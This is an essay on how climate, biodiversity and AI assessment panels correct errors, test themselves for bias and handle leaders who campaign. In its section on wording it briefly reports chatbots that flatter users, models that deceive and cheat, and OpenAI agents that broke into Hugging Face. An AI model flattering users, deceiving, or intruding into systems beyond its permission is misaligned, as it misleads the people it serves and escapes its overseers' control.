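One strength of the IPCC's protocol is that a single working-group leader who takes a claim of error seriously can keep it under consideration, and authors cannot end a dispute by refusing to agree. Another is that it distinguishes errors from outdated findings. It covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had, so nobody can use it to add new research or reopen a difference of opinion.

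The IPCC's protocol for correcting errors is slow. The deadlines for a disputed error add up to eight months, and some steps have no deadline. In the draft protocol, the IPCC (2010) gave its independent experts one month to write a correction. If they found no error, the chair had two weeks to publish an explanation on the IPCC's website. The final version allows two months for each and requires the IPCC to send the result only to the person who complained. Outsiders therefore cannot see how many claims the IPCC has rejected, or why. PBL had recommended a public website for submitting possible errors, but the IPCC set up an email address.

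Some users of the protocol are also dissatisfied with it. In a paper for the March 2026 session, the IPCC (2026) records Germany's complaint that the publication of errors is inconsistent across reports. Germany also wanted the IPCC to tell governments when it changes corrections they have submitted. Skea, the IPCC's chair, pointed out that a mislabelled line in a graph is not a typographical error, so it has to go through the longer procedure. He suggested replacing "typographical" with "editorial". The protocol was not among the 12 topics the IPCC's bureau prioritised.

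### Other panels and the two AI assessments

The IPBES rules say that review should remove errors "well before" publication, but they also cover errors that remain. A reader can report a possible error to the secretariat, which asks the assessment's co-chairs to investigate. The co-chairs must correct a confirmed error without undue delay or explain in writing why no action is necessary. IPBES uses a similar process for complaints about plagiarism or authorship. The error process is much simpler than the IPCC's protocol, but it has no fixed deadlines, and the first people to investigate are the co-chairs who led the authors.

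Under the ozone technology panel's terms of reference, any member of the public can comment on a report by one of its committees, and the committee's co-chairs must respond. If they don't, the person can take the comment to the full panel. The terms have no separate procedure for errors, but because the panel reports every year, it can also correct many errors in its next report.

The British government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* sets no procedure for correcting errors found after publication. It gives the chair the final decision on wording, so he can presumably correct the text at any time. It also says the rules should be reviewed before further reports, which would have been an opportunity to add a correction procedure. The only change logged on the government's page for the January 2025 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, was the addition of translated summaries.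 The report has since moved to its own website.

In February 2026, two days after announcing the second edition, the chair's office reissued its press release with a notice at the top that the text had changed. A note at the end, under the name of the International AI Safety Report (2026), listed the changes as an added link and one more quotation. Neither change corrected an error, but the same two notes would also work in a corrected report.

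The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July 2026 that any snapshot of AI "requires a commitment to revision", and promised to update its preliminary report during the year. It gave no procedure for correcting mistakes and no address for reporting them. The promise to keep earlier versions of the September brief online is useful, but readers would have to compare versions themselves unless the panel lists the changes.

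The preliminary report has some mistakes to correct. At least eight works appear twice in its reference list under different numbers, including the 2026 Safety Report and a well-known experiment on AI and writing. This does little harm, although a reader who counts references may think a claim has more support than it does. The panel also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The figure probably comes from work by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who used 1940 as their starting point. If so, the year is wrong, but the argument about technology creating jobs is unaffected.

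| Body | Who first examines a claim | Deadlines | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Current leaders of the working group | Up to eight months for a disputed error, plus steps without a deadline | Corrections and contested errata, but not rejected claims |
| IPBES | The assessment's co-chairs | "Without undue delay" | Corrected reports |
| Ozone technology panel | The committee's co-chairs | None | Later reports |
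| International AI Safety Report | No procedure in its 2024 rules | None | Changes, if the chair announces them |
| UN AI panel | No procedure in its preliminary report | None | Successive versions of its September brief |

### Which claims to check and how fast to answer

No panel can check everything thoroughly. Tracing 10,000 statements to their original sources, at one working day each, would take one person about 45 years. Checking 50 headline claims would take 50 days, which several people could share. If each of those claims is 99.9% likely to be right before a second check, there is a 95% chance that all 50 are right. A second check that catches nine out of ten remaining errors would raise that chance to 99.5%. The checker should not have drafted the text and must read the original study or data. Checking against WWF's report would have confirmed the IPCC's mistaken date of 2035 for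 the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers.

Checking only the headlines would have missed the glacier error, though, because the claim was not in the summary for policymakers. Journalists chose it because it was specific and alarming, and they can do the same with any sentence in a report. A panel should therefore also check claims in the chapters that would make news if they were wrong, especially precise dates, large numbers, claims that rest on a single source, and passages that a reviewer has called contradictory. The glacier paragraph had all of these features. In an AI report, such claims would include a date by which AI will replace some profession, or a statement that a named model can help to make a weapon.

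An AI panel also has to respond to reported errors faster than the IPCC does. The UN AI panel reports every year, so an eight-month argument over an error would last until its next report was almost finished. The panel could publicly acknowledge a serious claim of error within two working days, correct an obvious mistake within two weeks and rule on a disputed one within a month. The IPCC considered similar deadlines in 2010. If the experts need longer, the panel can mark the disputed sentence as under review so that officials know not to rely on it.

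If the panel rushes a correction, it may make a new error or give in to whoever complains loudest. A developer might describe an unwelcome conclusion as a factual error, and AI tools make it easy to produce hundreds of plausible complaints. The panel can require each complaint to identify the sentence and supply evidence, then deal first with those that would change a finding. It should accept anonymous complaints, which the IPCC's form does not allow for, because the person who knows that a test result is wrong may work for the company that published it. Someone other than the authors should decide disputed cases, and the panel should publish its reasons even when it rejects a complaint.

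A correction has to reach the people who read the error. A panel could put it at the top of the online report, show the old and new wording, and say whether any headline finding changes. It could send the same note to governments and to journalists who received the original. The panel should correct press releases in the same way. Anyone who repeats the UN official's claim that the preliminary report's findings were "independently verified" will be spreading an error that is not in the report.

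Corrections and updates need different labels. If a model's test score was right in May and a new model doubles it in July, the panel has made no mistake, and calling the new figure a correction would make its work look careless. If the panel copied the score wrongly in May, calling the change an update would hide the error. A dated list with separate headings for the two would take little work and, after a few years, would show which kinds of statement the panel most often gets wrong.

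## Testing the assessment for bias

A panel can correct every factual mistake and still be biased, because bias is a pattern across many statements, each of which may be defensible on its own. Critics also mean different things by bias, and each needs its own test. They may be complaining that a panel's conclusions lean towards alarm or reassurance, that it covers the wrong topics, that its wording favours one side, or that its leaders campaign for a cause.

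| Accusation | Test | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased conclusions | Compare old projections with what happened | Most misses fall on the same side |
| Biased choice of topics | Compare the report's emphasis with a ranking made by outsiders | Large gaps that the panel can't explain |
| Biased framing | Rewrite key sentences in other accurate words | Readers reach different views on who should act |
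| Campaigning leaders | Compare leaders' statements with the report | Leaders recommend things the report doesn't, or the text drifts towards their views |

### Comparing old projections with what happened

Climate scientists have been publishing projections long enough for others to check them. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with later measurements. Ten agreed with the measurements within the statistical uncertainty. The other seven split as evenly as possible, with four projecting too much warming and three too little.

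A projection can be wrong because the modellers misunderstood the climate or because they guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate these errors, the team compared warming with forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap. If Δ*T* is the warming and Δ*F* the change in forcing, in watts per square metre, then 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F* gives the warming that goes with a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations, while two showed too much warming for a given forcing and one showed too little.

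The best-known inaccurate projection is the middle scenario that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988, which overstated later warming by about 54%. Their model responded to forcing much as the real climate did, but they had expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, including CFCs. Governments were about to phase out CFCs, so part of the apparent exaggeration probably came from action that reduced the danger. An AI panel could likewise seem to have exaggerated a risk if its warnings lead companies to add safeguards.

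Only three of the 17 projections came from IPCC reports, so the study is more a test of climate models than of the IPCC. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author, also works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model. However, the team published its code, so a sceptic can repeat the work. The team also reported that most of the projections assumed more carbon dioxide than the air later contained. In some, the concentration rose twice as fast as it did in reality. Several models from the 1970s got the temperature right partly because they responded rather strongly to carbon dioxide, which offset their omission of other greenhouse gases.

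The evidence on sea level leans slightly towards understatement. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf of Tulane University compared the projections in the IPCC's 1996 report with three decades of satellite data. The IPCC's most likely value for the rise since then was 8 cm, and satellites measured about 9 cm, according to heise online's *Climate change*. Plaisance (2025), in *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, calls the projections "remarkably accurate". But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 cm, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 cm. A 2012 check by Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave was less favourable. It found that the sea had risen by 3.2 mm a year since 1993, against a best estimate of 2.0 mm in later IPCC projections.

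Planners need local figures more than a global average, and Dangendorf said in the Tulane University release that providing them is now the main challenge. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested the regional projections from the IPCC's fifth assessment. It found that, after natural variability was filtered out, the projections agreed with satellite data, within their 90% range, over 96% of the ocean. The projections for water and ice moving from land to sea tended to be too high, which is the opposite of the IPCC's error in 1996.

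These studies don't support the charge that climate assessments are alarmist. They give the "least drama" thesis some support on ice sheets and none on temperature. They cover only central estimates over a few decades, so they cannot show whether the IPCC has correctly judged the worst outcomes for 2100.

### How many outcomes a fair test needs

Suppose a panel makes 12 measurable projections and its errors are independent and unbiased, so that each outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the projection. The chance that 10 or more outcomes fall above is (66 + 12 + 1)/4,096, or about 1.9%. A split of 10 to 2 or more lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so it would be fairly good evidence of bias.

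A more even split would prove much less. If the panel leaned enough that 70% of outcomes tended to fall on one side, such a test with 12 outcomes would detect the lean only about a quarter of the time. With 50 outcomes, an assessor could look for 33 or more on one side. A panel with no lean would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time, and the test would detect a 70% lean 78% of the time.

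Independence is the harder condition to meet for AI, because most forecasts about AI depend on how fast the models improve. If progress is faster than a panel expected, that one mistake may make a dozen of its forecasts too low. An assessor should therefore group related forecasts and count each group once.

### Which Safety Report statements can be scored

The 2026 International AI Safety Report makes some statements about what AI may be able to do by 2030 that someone could check, and others that no outcome could contradict.

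| Statement | Can someone score it? |
|---|---|
| Experts saw a 50% chance of AI scoring 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030 | Yes |
| If the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time kept doubling every seven months, it would reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 | Yes, if evaluators keep the 80% measure |
| If computing power for training kept growing fivefold a year, it would be about 3,000 times greater by 2030 | Yes, if outsiders can still estimate it |
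| AI experts put the chance of six years' progress happening in two at 20%, and skilled general forecasters put it at 8% | Only with an agreed measure of progress |
| By 2030, progress could plausibly have stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated | No |

The early results suggest that the Safety Report understates what AI can do. The UN AI panel reported a best FrontierMath score of 88% in 2026. If that figure covers comparable problems, AI passed the level the experts forecast for 2030 about four years early. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, about half the seven months in the Safety Report, although METR's figure is for tasks that models complete half the time. Both results reflect the same fast progress, so they count as roughly one miss.

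Hausfather's method suits the statements about trends because they are conditional. If developers used more computing power than the writers assumed, an assessor could check whether capabilities rose by the amount expected for the power actually used. If not, the writers would have misjudged the technology as well as the level of investment.

Probabilities need a different score. A common one is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If six years of progress happened in two, the AI experts would score (1 − 0.20)², or 0.64, and the general forecasters would score 0.85. If it didn't, the experts would score 0.04 and the general forecasters 0.006. It would take more than one event to show which group forecasts better, though a few dozen could be enough.

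The OECD supplied the four scenarios, and the Safety Report calls them all plausible. They range from stagnation to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Progress in 2026 has largely contradicted the first scenario, in which gains level off after 2025, but nobody can mark the report wrong for calling it plausible. The writers could fix this by giving each scenario a probability, with the four adding up to 100%.

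A panel could also forecast AI capabilities well and still exaggerate the harm those capabilities cause. It should therefore make dated forecasts about harm, such as the share of reported cyberattacks in which an AI agent carried out most of the attack, and have someone outside the panel score them.

### Who writes, and whose future the scenarios describe

The IPCC now draws more of its authors from developing countries and former communist economies. They made up 37% of authors in its fifth assessment cycle, 44% of the 721 chosen for its sixth, and just over half of the 664 chosen for the current one. These totals don't show the big gaps between countries. In 2011 Debra Ho-Lem, Hisham Zerriffi and Milind Kandlikar reported that 45% of countries, all of them developing, had never had an IPCC author.

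Even a balanced team can only assess existing research, and a few modelling groups, mostly in rich countries, produce many of the scenarios for cutting emissions. Their models usually look for the cheapest cuts anywhere in the world. Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman examined more than 500 scenarios from the IPCC's sixth assessment. They found that average incomes in sub-Saharan Africa and most of Asia outside China would still be below the world average in 2050, and that large gaps in energy use would remain. An Indian negotiator could fairly ask why the assessment takes that future as its starting point.

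Negotiators received detailed figures for the cheapest cuts but few for a fairer division of the cost. Modellers can answer that the scenarios show where cuts cost least, and that rich countries could still pay for cuts made elsewhere, but the IPCC acknowledged that most of the scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity. The test for bias here is to run the models again with different assumptions about fairness and see which headline results change. The IPCC can't commission that research, but it can point out that the research is missing.

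The International AI Safety Report's teams are much less geographically diverse. It lists 33 writers besides the chair, 31 of them with an institution. Only one of those institutions, Concordia AI in Beijing, is outside Europe and North America. The senior advisers are a little more varied, since four of the 24 work at universities in Brazil, Chile and China. Governments including Kenya, Nigeria and India nominated people who comment on the drafts but don't write them.

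The geographic imbalance among the writers matters less for research on frontier models than it would for climate research, because a few companies in a few countries build the models. Some of those companies are Chinese, however, and only one writer is at a Chinese organisation. The imbalance matters more for the chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues write that probably fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A writer who lived there might have asked different questions about how AI will affect work.

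### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Tucker, Dignum and their colleagues complained in Tech Policy Press in July that the UN AI panel's preliminary report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, and gave "much thinner treatment" to the inequalities and scattered harms that existing systems cause. They also thought the panel had dwelt on the weaknesses of untested governance frameworks instead of building on laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the group was not writing as its opponents.

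The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grouped its findings under seven headings, which include economics, human rights and democracy, and culture and child safety. That list doesn't support the complaint, although headings show only that a topic is present. At the launch, both co-chairs stressed the gravest dangers. Bengio spoke of catastrophic harm, and Ressa said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. A minister who read only their statements would have found the emphasis that Tucker's group objected to.

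An outside ranking of risks gives a rough check on the assessment's emphasis. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which questions experts over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They expected the most severe harm over the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. These results support giving severe risks a prominent place, but they also support part of the criticism, because false information and concentrated power are already problems and don't depend on an AI system escaping control.

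The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. The definition of "catastrophic" included a financial loss of over $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005. A panel that repeated the finding without the definition could fairly be accused of alarmism.

Other people fear that a broad assessment draws attention away from the worst risks. A body that has to satisfy every government may give the possible loss of control over AI one chapter among many, and busy officials may conclude that it matters no more than the other problems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar complaint when he called the wide-ranging Paris AI summit of February 2025 a missed opportunity. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper had suggested dividing the work between a broad UN report and a narrower one by independent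 scientists. The two AI assessments moved towards that division when the Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026.

This is a reasonable answer to both complaints, provided that the UN panel covers present harms in depth. Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely that people don't have to choose between AI ethics, which deals largely with such harms, and AI safety. That is true of a research programme, but people writing a report with a page limit constantly have to choose how much space to give each.

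A panel can make those choices testable by publishing its criteria and scores. In an invented example scored out of 10, loss of control gets 10 for severity and 2 for harm already visible, while biased hiring software gets 4 and 9. With equal weights, hiring software ranks first, 13 to 12. If severity counts double, loss of control ranks first, 22 to 17. Science can't determine which order is right, but a government that could see the scores could tell whether it disagreed with the panel about the evidence or about the weights.

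### Words that take a side

IPBES spent years arguing over what to call the things people get from nature. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large UN-backed study of 2005, had made "ecosystem services" the standard term. Bolivia and others disliked it because it seemed to treat nature as a supplier of priced goods. The 2013 IPBES framework used several vocabularies, so one box in its main diagram stood for both "ecosystem goods and services" and "nature's gifts". In 2017 IPBES adopted a single new phrase, "nature's contributions to people".

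Sandra Díaz and colleagues defended the phrase "nature's contributions to people" in *Science* in January 2018. They argued that ecologists and economists had dominated work on ecosystem services, and that the new approach gave more room to culture, the social sciences and indigenous knowledge. The approach's 18 categories could also cover contributions that harm people, such as disease. Many specialists in ecosystem services were annoyed and replied that their field had included cultural values for years, and that a new name would confuse officials who had only just learned the old one. Leon Braat, who edited the journal *Ecosystem Services*, published five reasons why the journal would have rejected the paper.

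The change in wording seems to have had little effect on the main finding. In 2005 the Millennium Assessment reported that people were degrading or overusing 15 of the 24 services it examined. In 2019 IPBES reported that 14 of the 18 contributions it assessed had declined since 1970. The lists differ too much to compare the fractions, but a minister would have got much the same message from both. The new phrase mattered mainly for legitimacy, since some governments and communities could now recognise their own view of nature in the report. It is hard to say whether that was worth alienating part of the research community.

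With AI, word choice may have more effect on policy, because it can change who appears to be responsible. Salvaggio compared the UN panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. EU lawmakers, who borrowed most of their wording from the OECD in 2024, wrote that AI is "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which implies a designer. The UN panel left those words out and wrote that AI systems "learn from experience represented by data". Salvaggio calls the result a "system from nowhere". He also points out that the report hardly mentions the people who label training data, except where it describes human-labelled data as a bottleneck.

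Rewriting individual sentences is a good way to test Salvaggio's argument. The panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users. It could also have written that companies trained chatbots on people's ratings, which rewarded flattery, and then released them. That version is just as accurate and identifies company decisions a regulator could examine, so Salvaggio is right about this sentence.

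He is less convincing on deception. He writes that models did not learn to lie, and that developers prompted them with language that allowed it. But nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, and a sentence naming only the developer would suggest that somebody did. To be accurate, an author has to write both that the company chose the training and that it did not intend the behaviour. This takes a longer sentence, which may be one reason authors avoid it.

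Salvaggio holds up the IPCC as a model because it repeatedly states that human activity causes global warming. But that phrase leaves out whose activity it is. In 2014, IPCC authors tried to include charts of emissions by countries' income, and governments had them deleted. No government can delete anything from the report of the UN's AI panel, so the panel has less excuse for vagueness. A critic could measure this vagueness by counting how many of the report's sentences about harm name a company, government or person as the actor.

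### Leaders who campaign

The science academies warned in their 2010 review of the IPCC that straying into advocacy could only hurt its credibility. Critics had objected to public remarks by IPCC leaders that seemed to favour particular policies. In the communications strategy it adopted in 2012, the IPCC asks people who speak for it to keep to its reports and avoid anything that looks like advocacy. Authors can still give their own opinions if they make clear they are speaking for themselves.

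The distinction between a chair's official position and personal views is hard to maintain in practice. In 2009 Pachauri told AFP that as chair of the IPCC he could not take a position on a target for carbon dioxide, but that as a human being he fully supported limiting the concentration to 350 parts per million. Although he described his two roles correctly, most readers probably remembered that the head of the IPCC wanted a limit of 350.

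The UN AI panel has a weaker rule. The General Assembly's resolution bans prescription in the panel's reports but not in what members say elsewhere, although UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Officials around the panel have not been restrained either. At the July launch, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres praised "unbiased understanding" of AI and then told governments, "Do not wait." He is entitled to say so as Secretary-General, but the co-chairs were beside him, and a listener could easily have taken his message for the panel's.

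Bengio's views were already public when the British government appointed him to lead the Safety Report in November 2023. In March of that year, he had signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, as Fortune (2023) reported. When the second edition came out in February 2026, he mostly explained its contents. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", which fairly summarizes what the edition says about deception and cheating by models.

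Bengio went further on 23 September, two days after the panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach. He told the UN Security Council that governments should license frontier AI and require liability insurance, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The panel is not allowed to make recommendations like these in its reports. The South Dakota blog Dakota Free Press introduced Bengio to its readers as the panel's co-chair in *Computer Scientists to Security Council* (2026).

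On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter to researchers at the frontier companies. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that people who truly put safety first should leave. He wrote that he wasn't judging those who stayed, since insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. He also wrote that LawZero and similar groups lacked time "and people like you", though Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

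The letter was therefore partly a recruitment appeal for an organisation he leads. Germany is also one of the UN panel's four named donors. Nothing suggests that the German money affected the panel's work, but a conflict committee would have wanted to look at the connection.

None of this shows that the reports themselves are biased. The Safety Report's February statement on loss of control was less alarming than its chair's warnings, and he left it unchanged. The UN panel's May 2027 report will be a better test, because readers can compare its statements on licensing and liability with what the panel's co-chair has already asked for.

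### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Experiments suggest that advocacy often doesn't make a scientist less credible. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a post by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he only described a finding, while in others he urged people to act or backed a particular policy. Readers found him about equally credible in almost every version, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power.

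A later study found a much larger effect. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020, and Floyd Jiuyun Zhang showed the endorsement to some of the 4,260 people in an experiment published in 2023. Seeing it greatly reduced trust in the journal among Donald Trump's supporters and made them less willing to read its articles on Covid-19 vaccines. It did little to raise trust among Biden's supporters.

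Endorsing a candidate is more partisan than asking for AI licences, and neither experiment involved officials judging the chair of an assessment. But together the experiments suggest that advocacy does little damage to credibility with the average reader and a lot with people on the other side, whom a neutral assessment most needs to reach. A US government that already rejects the UN panel could use the October letter to argue that the panel is a campaign against American companies.

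There is also a strong case for speaking out. Bengio writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe his own work was harmless, and he wonders whether the world would be better off if he and others had listened sooner. It is unreasonable to expect someone who thinks a catastrophe may be near to wait for an annual report to warn people. Silence wouldn't make Bengio more neutral either, since he would hold the same opinions and readers would know less about them. He wasn't alone in calling for a slowdown. By his account, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic made very similar speeches to the Security Council. A rule against speaking out would also drive away some of the best candidates for the job.

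The objection is to Bengio both campaigning and leading two assessments. He could campaign just as freely without leading them, and other people could lead them, though perhaps not as well. A workable rule would let leaders explain the findings and say how worried they are, but those who recommended particular laws or told people where to work would give up control over the passages on those subjects.

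The UN panel could apply this rule now. Ressa or a vice-chair could oversee the passages on licensing, liability and the approach that LawZero favours, and the panel could announce the arrangement before the May 2027 report. It would have to choose that person carefully, since Ressa has campaigned for years against the technology platforms. The Safety Report would need a bigger change, because its chair makes the final decision on all its content. The British government could appoint a second scientist to sign off on any chapter that covers a policy the chair has publicly supported.
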